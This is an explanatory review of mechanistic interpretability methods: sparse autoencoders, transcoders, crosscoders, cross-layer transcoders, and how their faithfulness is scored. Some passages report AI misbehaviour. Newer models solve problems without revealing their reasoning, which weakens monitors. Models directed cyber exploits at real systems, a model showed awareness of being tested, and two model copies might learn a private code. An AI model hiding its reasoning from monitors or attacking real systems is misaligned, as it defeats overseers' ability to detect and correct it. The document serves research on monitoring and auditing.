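# Interpreting neural networks through their weights and cross-layer structure

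## What a network computes and what a dictionary of activations shows

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the network does its task well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design this procedure, and so specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output.

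Researchers can study a network's parameters, the numbers that stay fixed after training, or its activations, the numbers it computes anew for each word of an input. Most work on language models has looked at activations, usually one layer at a time. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading activations does not immediately explain the computations behind them. Some newer methods therefore try to describe the computation itself or follow it across several layers. Researchers disagree about how much these methods add and whether they describe the model accurately.

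### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector, the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and its value at any point is simply a sum:

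residual stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier layers

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, which are scores for each possible next token, and a standard function converts these scores into probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because layers add to it and do not overwrite it. Whatever one layer writes stays until a later layer cancels it.

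Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between token positions through several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at every token up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then adds up the value vectors from these positions, using those weights, and writes the result into the stream at the current token. Separate matrices determine which positions a head attends to and what information it moves. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". The query-key side of a suitable head picks out "Sally", the word after the earlier "Aunt", and the output-value side copies it forward so that the model can predict it.

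The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

MLP(x) = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b)

where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit between the two matrices is a neuron. A neuron reads one direction of the stream through its row of W_in, passes the result through the ReLU, and writes another direction through its column of W_out. Many recent models use smoother functions or add a multiplication at this step, but the pattern of reading, bending and writing is the same. The bend matters a great deal, since without it the two matrices would collapse into one and the MLP could only rescale and rotate its input.

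The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons passing information through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count a hundred times as many neurons as stream dimensions before layer 25 of a 50-layer model, and all of these must pass information through the stream to an equal number of neurons after it.

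### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network also represented extra features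 in overlapping directions, with some interference between them.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example that can be checked by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Both are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0. At p = 0.01 that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the method recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. The method therefore needs rare features and a non-linear step, which an MLP provides.

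If features hide in overlapping directions, one may try to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that does this for the activations at one layer. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. For an activation vector x, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues computes

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It decides which entries of z are active, and z is much longer than x. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active entry. Training lowers a loss with two terms:

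loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the entries' sizes, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy x by using all its directions at once. The penalty pushes it to reconstruct each activation from only a few. The sum of sizes is a proxy for the number of active entries, and it lets the SAE lower its loss by making correct entries slightly too small. Later designs avoid this in various ways, for instance by keeping only the k largest entries.

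Researchers call each learned unit a feature, hoping that it matches something the network itself represents. Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latent" because the match still has to be shown.

There is some evidence that features found from activations also matter to the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and examined several features closely. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This was an independent check, because the SAE was trained only on the activations, with no information about their later effects. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. Arabic appeared only once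 among the twenty strongest examples for each of the neurons.

The number of features depends on how large a dictionary one trains. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one favoured letters, one favoured digits, and one responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. This division of a general feature into narrower ones is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a large stock of fine-grained features, which small dictionaries summarise. The third base64 feature fits this conjecture, since it picked up a real distinction that nobody had looked for. But splitting also occurs when the data contain no finer features, because a sparsity penalty alone can reward it. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and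 colleagues on artificial data made from exactly two features, in which a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 units had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Suppose an SAE works perfectly and finds a feature that is active exactly when two things, a and b, are both present. The network could have computed this feature with any of the following three functions.

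| a, b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a × b | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.8 |

When a and b are always 0 or 1, the outputs are identical, so a dictionary learned from those outputs must find the same feature in all three cases. The label "a and b" is correct each time, but we cannot determine from it which function the network uses, even with more data of the same kind.

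The functions differ when the inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), their outputs are 0, 0.25 and 0.5. At (0.9, 0.8), a slight increase in a raises the first function by the same amount, raises the second by 0.8 times that amount, and leaves the third unchanged. A researcher who asks how much a contributes to the output would therefore get a different answer for each function.

A description of the network's ordinary behaviour can ignore this difference if values between 0 and 1 never occur. The difference matters when people use the description to predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs, or when they intervene on the network. One common intervention is ablation, which means switching a unit off, wholly or partly, to see what changes. Turning a and b down to half strength produces values on which the three functions differ.

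The parameters show which function the network computes. The first function is one neuron with input weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. For inputs that are never negative, min(a, b) equals ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − b), which takes two neurons with different weights. Computing the product exactly requires a component that multiplies. The weights of a real model are much harder to read, partly because of superposition and partly because different weights can implement the same function. For example, reordering the neurons does not change the function, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights.

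In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah (2025) distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation. A dictionary of activations, such as an SAE's, is a choice of coordinates. That choice may make the computation hard to follow, but the dictionary is a valid account of what the activations contain if it rebuilds them from understandable pieces. A method that offers a substitute for the computation carries a further risk, because it can produce the right outputs through different steps from the network's, much as two sorting algorithms can return the same list after different steps.

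### What a method breaks up and how far its units reach

Shi and colleagues sort the methods by their target. Leaving aside probes, which test for a property the researcher named in advance, the targets are activations, the input-output map of a layer, and the parameters. How far a single unit reaches is a separate choice, and the two choices together form a grid.

| What the method breaks up | Units within one layer | Units that reach across layers |
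|---|---|---|
| Activations | Sparse autoencoder | Crosscoder |
| A layer's input-output map | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
| Parameters | Subcomponents of one weight matrix; direct reading of one matrix | Groups of subcomponents; products of matrices from different layers |

A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features read from or write to several layers at once. A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Parameter decomposition splits weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original. Direct reading leaves the matrices whole and looks for structure in them, or multiplies one layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix.

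The grid shows two separate ways of going beyond SAEs, though people often speak of them as one step. The first is to model computation, which a per-layer transcoder does within a single layer. The second is to span layers, which a crosscoder does while still describing only activations. A cross-layer transcoder makes both changes, so when it does better than an SAE at some task, the gain could come from either. Only a comparison that holds one of them fixed can separate their effects.

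The bottom row is less tidy than the others because the newer parameter methods produce pieces that each sit inside one matrix. Describing a mechanism that spans several layers therefore requires a further step to group those pieces.

### How researchers score these methods

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of units active at once, usually per token. A lower L0 means fewer units to examine for each token. L0 is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy, because explaining less can also lower it.

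Variance unexplained is the share of the target's variance that a reconstruction misses. It equals the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average squared distance of x from its mean, where x is the target and x̂ is the reconstruction. The target is the activation for an SAE and the MLP's output for a transcoder. The measure treats all variation alike, whether or not the model uses it. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction, while a dictionary also trained on effects later in the model had two. When the experimenters replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at positions after the first token, the model's output barely changed.

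Other measures are based on the model's output. The researcher runs the model, replaces the activation (or the whole MLP) with the method's version, and lets the remaining layers run normally. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the rise in loss measures how much worse the model predicts after the swap. Some papers convert this into a percentage of loss recovered, relative to a baseline in which the layer is knocked out. The percentage then depends on how the layer is knocked out. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally and 3.2 after the swap. If setting the layer to zero gives a loss of 10, the method has recovered 97%. If setting it to its average value gives 5, the same method has recovered 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

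Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so a swapped model can reach the same loss with quite different predictions. KL divergence compares the two full sets of probabilities. It is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the original model's probability and q is the swapped model's, and it is zero only if the two sets match exactly. A cruder measure is how often both models rank the same token first. The two measures can disagree. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 and the swapped model reverses them, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.005. If there are only two possible words and the original gives one of them 0.99 while the swapped model gives it 0.51, the top token stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.62.

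None of these numbers measures mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation uses the same intermediate steps as the model. Shi and colleagues distinguish it from what they call functional substitution, where a replacement merely preserves the model's behaviour. They require a faithful explanation to predict what happens, inside the model and in its output, under changes it was not fitted to. For example, if a network computes min(a, b) on inputs that are always 0 or 1, replacing it with a × b gives a perfect result on every score above. The mistake shows only when someone tries an input between 0 and 1, turns a unit partly down, or compares the Jacobians, the matrices of slopes that describe how a small change in a layer's input changes its output.

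## The case for reading activations one layer at a time

An SAE describes the activations at one layer and leaves all the computation to the network's own weights. It doesn't try to explain the network's mechanism, so it avoids the risk of explaining it wrongly. This aim is less ambitious, but the argument for it is that it leads to fewer mistakes, takes less work, and is enough for many practical tasks, such as monitoring a deployed model for signs of trouble.

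### Why a dictionary has fewer ways to mislead

For any activation x, one can write

x = b_d + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where the d's are the dictionary's directions, the z's are their strengths on this input, and e is whatever the dictionary missed. The equation is exact on every input, familiar or not, because e is by definition the difference. If a new kind of input defeats the dictionary, e becomes large, and anyone who measures it will notice. Putting the whole right-hand side back into the model changes nothing.

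A transcoder's error is just as easy to measure, but a transcoder with a small error can still have a false mechanism, which is why Olah writes that "much can be forgiven" when one models representation. He also admits that he underappreciated how radical the 2024 move from SAEs to transcoders was. Researchers had good reason to switch, because tracing how one SAE feature affects a later one requires approximating what happens inside the MLP's non-linearity, whereas transcoder features interact linearly. But transcoders introduced a new kind of error, which Olah demonstrates with a small network that computes absolute values.

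Olah sorts the complaints about SAEs and transcoders into two groups. Some concern mechanistic faithfulness, and others concern simplicity, meaning whether the method describes things in the cleanest way. For example, a model might represent a quantity as a continuous curve, which a dictionary approximates with many separate features. Olah thinks this makes the model harder to understand but is less serious than a false mechanism. He presents these ideas as preliminary, but the division is useful because most of the known problems with SAEs concern simplicity.

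His assurance that a reader of activations "won't be misled" is too strong, however, because it holds for the coordinates but not for the labels people attach to them. Someone has to write each label by looking at the texts on which a feature is active, and a good label is weaker evidence than it seems. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation, and point out that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

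Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases in which SAEs, probes and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion, because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. An untrained network is an obvious one to try, because if a method finds equally convincing features there, we learn little from its descriptions about what training produced.

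### Cost and reach

Training an SAE requires only a collection of vectors. A researcher runs the model over some text, saves the activations at any one point, such as the residual stream or the output of an MLP or attention head, and then no longer needs the model. For the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, an SAE with 16,384 features has about 25 million weights. An SAE of this size is small enough to train many times, whereas a crosscoder has to fit several layers at once.

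Activations also feed directly into probes. The usual probe is logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that some property is present, for example that a user is asking for help with a crime. The probe learns w and b from labelled examples. Since the model has already computed x, the extra cost is one multiplication per dimension, so a company can run the probe on live traffic. The encoder of a ReLU SAE has almost the same form, so anyone who finds a useful feature already has a detector for it, without collecting labels first.

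### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on the more ambitious goal of breaking models into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announces in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Such translation tools already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

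Part of the reason for the change is that the main alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is getting weaker. It works only if the model writes down what matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, including cyber exploits its models directed at real systems. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

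Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year before. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, opens with Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two announcements show that two of the teams with the most experience of seeking a full account now expect more from other work in the near term, though they don't prove that a full account is out of reach.

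The natural language autoencoder is an example of the translation approach. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation from a middle-to-late layer in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The design is the same as an SAE's, except that the bottleneck is a passage of English instead of a short list of active features.

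This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle learn a code that only they can decode. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of the preceding text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The copies explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60–80% after further training.

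Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped the team trace a fault in the model to its training data. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The generated explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a Russian speaker, despite the English prompt. The team then found malformed training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

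The explanations also contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so they read for themes and check anything important by other means. A dictionary carries less of this risk because it produces a list of coordinates, which contains no claims about the world.

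Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another readout, the J++ lens, a single linear map for each layer that shows which concepts are represented there. Its predecessor averaged Jacobians over many token positions with equal weight, even though some positions were very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the bad groups. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

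### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If an SAE found the model's own features, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and with several SAE designs. SAEs that keep only the k largest entries were less stable across seeds than those with the older penalty on the sum of the entries, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model truly uses.

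In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% does not contradict the 30% for Llama, because the models differ and the Llama dictionary was eight times as large.

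The unstable features matter less to the model, at least on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate run, removed four times as many unstable ones, because these are active less often. Removing the unstable features made little difference to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did clear damage. The two groups also differ in content: "substring" occurs in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32% respectively. Even if unstable features matter less on average, a rare one can still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active, and a safety monitor might need such a feature.

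Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose, for example, that some activations lie in a plane, spread evenly in all directions. Three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reach every point in the plane using positive amounts of at most two at a time, and so can three features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Neither set is better, and which one the SAE learns depends on the seed. Yet every direction in the first set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so all three features would appear to have disappeared under a matching test.

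In Olah's terms this is a problem of simplicity, as both sets describe the plane correctly. Still, a researcher who finds a feature in one dictionary cannot say that the model "has" that feature without checking other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues partly remedied this by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and using the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and stayed competitive on a standard set of interpretability tests. Some of its features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that the unstable directions contribute something.

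### When a simple probe is enough

If a dictionary finds the right concepts, a classifier built from those concepts should do well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They focused on difficult conditions, such as few labelled examples or many wrong labels, where ready-made concepts should help most. Classifiers built on SAE features did better on some tasks, but overall did not beat logistic regression and other simple methods applied to the raw activations.

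SAE features can't easily outperform the raw activations x because the SAE computes them from x. They contain no information that x lacks, and they lose whatever falls into the error e. They could outperform x only by making the right answer easier to learn.

The result is evidence against using dictionaries as classifiers, but not against reading activations at one layer, because logistic regression does that too. It also doesn't test dictionaries on the job they have the best claim to, which is finding things nobody knew to look for. All 113 tasks came with labels, which an auditor often lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test closer to an auditor's work, in which an AI agent had to discover what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could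 succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem. This is good evidence for unsupervised reading of activations, though it comes from text explanations and not from an SAE.

### What a list of features leaves out

Finding a feature at one layer does not show how earlier layers built it or what later layers do with it. Suppose feature i has strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, and a neuron in the next MLP has input weights w. Ignoring the rescaling that most models apply before each layer, the feature contributes zᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the neuron's input. The dictionary supplies zᵢ and dᵢ but not w, which is part of the model, so two features of equal strength may have completely different effects, and one may have none.

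The operator of a monitor often doesn't need to know how the model computed a signal. If a probe catches 95% of dangerous requests on fresh examples that resemble real traffic, the operator can rely on that figure. Researchers don't need to know this either when they use a reading only as a lead to investigate. Once the Anthropic team had found the malformed training data behind the Russian answers, they no longer needed the autoencoder's text as evidence for that explanation.

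Knowing how a model builds a feature matters more when conditions change. A feature that seems to track deception may really track phrases common in the test transcripts, and a monitor built on it would then fail where deceptive answers use other words. Knowing how the feature is built could expose this in advance. It is also necessary for predicting the side effects of an edit, or for deciding whether a worrying feature caused an action or merely accompanied it.

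Intervening on an activation can show whether what it represents affects the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose expected last word was "rabbit". The explanation generated from the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the residual stream. When the added difference was large enough, the model dropped "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", so the representation influences the rhyme. But the steering worked only about half the time. The model's plan for the rhyme may have its main effect at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be poor, and a reading at one layer is not enough to determine which.

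## The case for replacing layers with sparse substitutes

Tracing how one SAE feature affects another is difficult because the effect passes through the MLPs between them. A transcoder makes this easier by replacing an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. If the substitute approximates the MLP well enough, researchers can use it to follow the computation step by step from the prompt to the predicted next word.

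### Fixed links between features

The per-layer transcoder (PLT) replaces a single MLP and is itself an MLP with one hidden layer. For an input x it computes

z = ReLU(E x + b_e)

TC(x) = D z + b_d

where E is the encoder matrix and D is the decoder matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders with the loss

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

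This is the SAE's loss with the MLP's output as the target.

Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know how much an early feature contributes to a late one. The usual estimate multiplies the early feature's strength by a slope, which is how much the late feature changes per unit of change in the early one. The early feature acts through the MLP's neurons, so the slope depends on which of them are on. A neuron that computes ReLU(h − 1) has a slope of 0 at h = 0.5 and a slope of 1 at h = 2. The estimate is therefore specific to one input. If an early feature for Polish surnames activates a late feature in one sentence, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

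With transcoders, an early feature i adds its decoder direction dᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by its strength zᵢ. A feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction eⱼ. Because the stream is a sum, feature i's direct contribution to the input of feature j is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength of feature i, zᵢ, depends on the text, while the dot product is fixed by the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to feature j's input whenever zᵢ is 4. This formula covers the direct path through the stream and ignores normalisation, the rescaling before each layer. Paths through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend.

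The same calculation works for words, with a token's embedding in place of dᵢ. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest links included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues tested how useful such links are by choosing features at random and trying to explain them without looking at the text that activates them. They traced one feature back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and correctly guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

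Transcoders provide these links and do not appear to be less accurate or interpretable than SAEs. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they raised the model's loss no more than SAEs with the same number of active units. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features were judged interpretable. The loss comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

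Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a behaviour that other researchers had already explained in terms of neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small prefers to continue with a number above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 contributes much of this preference. They ran 100 prompts with different years and examined the transcoder features in that layer whose strength varied most. The top three each responded to a range of years and promoted the years after it. When they kept only some units and set the rest to zero, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons, up to 23 units. Performance dropped sharply with the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally. Even the whole transcoder did not match the original MLP, but a handful of its features recovered most of the behaviour.

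### Why a feature might span layers

A PLT treats each MLP as a separate step, but a model may spread one step over several MLPs. If we leave attention aside, two successive MLPs, M₁ and M₂, turn a stream x into

x + M₁(x) + M₂(x + M₁(x))

Two successive MLP layers, M₁ and M₂, turn an input x into x + M₁(x) + M₂(x + M₁(x)). If M₁'s output barely affects what M₂ computes, the result is close to x + M₁(x) + M₂(x), which is what one large MLP with both sets of neurons would compute. A feature can then be a combination of neurons from both layers, just as ordinary superposition combines neurons from one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and think it is natural in a model that has more layers than its computation has steps. A dictionary trained on either layer alone would capture only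 part of such a feature.

Their other argument is about features that stay in the stream once a layer has written them. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present from layer L to layer L+4. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, which then persists as well. With a separate SAE for each layer, features 1 and 2 each appear five times and feature 3 appears three times, for a total of 13. Most of the arrows between them only show that a feature in one layer causes its own copy in the next. An ideal crosscoder has three features, with arrows from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

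Some of the copies may reflect computation that the model actually performs. In many models the stream's values grow from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by their overall size, so earlier information shrinks unless later layers write it again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that PLTs represent this repeated amplification with a new feature in each layer, whereas a single feature that writes to many layers can represent all of it.

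Let x_l be the activations at layer l. A crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(Σ_l E_l x_l + b_e)

x̂_l = D_l z + b_l

loss = Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + Σᵢ zᵢ · Σ_l ‖d_{i,l}‖

where d_{i,l} is the direction that feature i writes at layer l. There is a single list of strengths z for the whole model, and each layer has its own decoder. A feature may therefore point in different directions in different layers, and what makes it one feature is that it is active on the same tokens throughout. The penalty charges each feature for every layer it writes to, in proportion to the length of what it writes there.

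This basic version is unsuited to tracing steps because a feature's strength can depend on layers that come after some of the layers it rebuilds. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried causal versions, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. One of these, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), predicts MLP outputs instead of rebuilding the stream. They warned even then that the causal steps in the CLT probably differ from those in the model itself.

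### The cross-layer transcoder

The CLT of Ameisen and colleagues has a set of features for every layer. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of the MLP there. The CLT computes

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} z₁ + D_{2→ℓ} z₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} z_ℓ

JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line predicts the output of one MLP from the features of its own layer and all earlier layers, with a separate decoder matrix for each of these layers. A PLT keeps only the last term.

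Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction error = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ · Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

The second sum runs over all features in all layers. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The vector dᵢ consists of feature i's decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to, joined end to end.

Because of this joining, a feature can span several layers with little added penalty. When a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, its joined vector has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, whereas the crosscoder's penalty above would use the sum of the lengths, which is 4. If the feature is strong enough for tanh to level off, the CLT's penalty is about λ for this feature and about 4λ for four separate copies. Training a CLT therefore favors merging repeated work into one feature, provided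 that the reconstruction doesn't suffer much. This gives shorter descriptions, but it also means that a feature's span across layers is partly a result of the training objective.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a frontier model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had about 88 active features per token and left 11.5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Haiku had 235 and left 21.7% unexplained.

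### From the transcoder to a replacement model

A trained CLT can replace all the MLPs at once. In this replacement model, attention runs as usual, but each layer adds the CLT's prediction to the residual stream instead of the MLP's output. This is a demanding test because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on these altered inputs.

With the largest CLT, the replacement model and the 18-layer original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random from an open dataset similar to pretraining data, and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes cases where agreement would be easy, such as the end of a long word. Leaving out the original's mistakes may instead raise the agreement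 rate, because a correct token is probably easier to match than an arbitrary wrong one. The 50% is therefore hard to compare with agreement figures from other tests, and it does not mean that the CLT explains half of the model's computation.

*DifFRACT* (2026) describes full replacement in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], where all 32 MLPs were replaced without error correction. The images kept the original's composition, objects and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. An image can tolerate many small errors that would change the next token in a text, so this result is compatible with the one for language models.

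A replacement model that agrees only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They first run the original model on the prompt and record where every attention head attends and what number every normalisation step divides by. They then freeze these values, replace the MLPs with the CLT, and add an error term at each layer and token position:

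error = true MLP output − CLT's prediction

| | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | CLT's prediction | CLT's prediction plus a fixed error term |
| Attention patterns and normalisation | Computed afresh | Frozen at the original's values |
| Valid for | Any prompt | One prompt |
| Agreement with the original | 50% of test prompts (18-layer model) | Exact, by construction |

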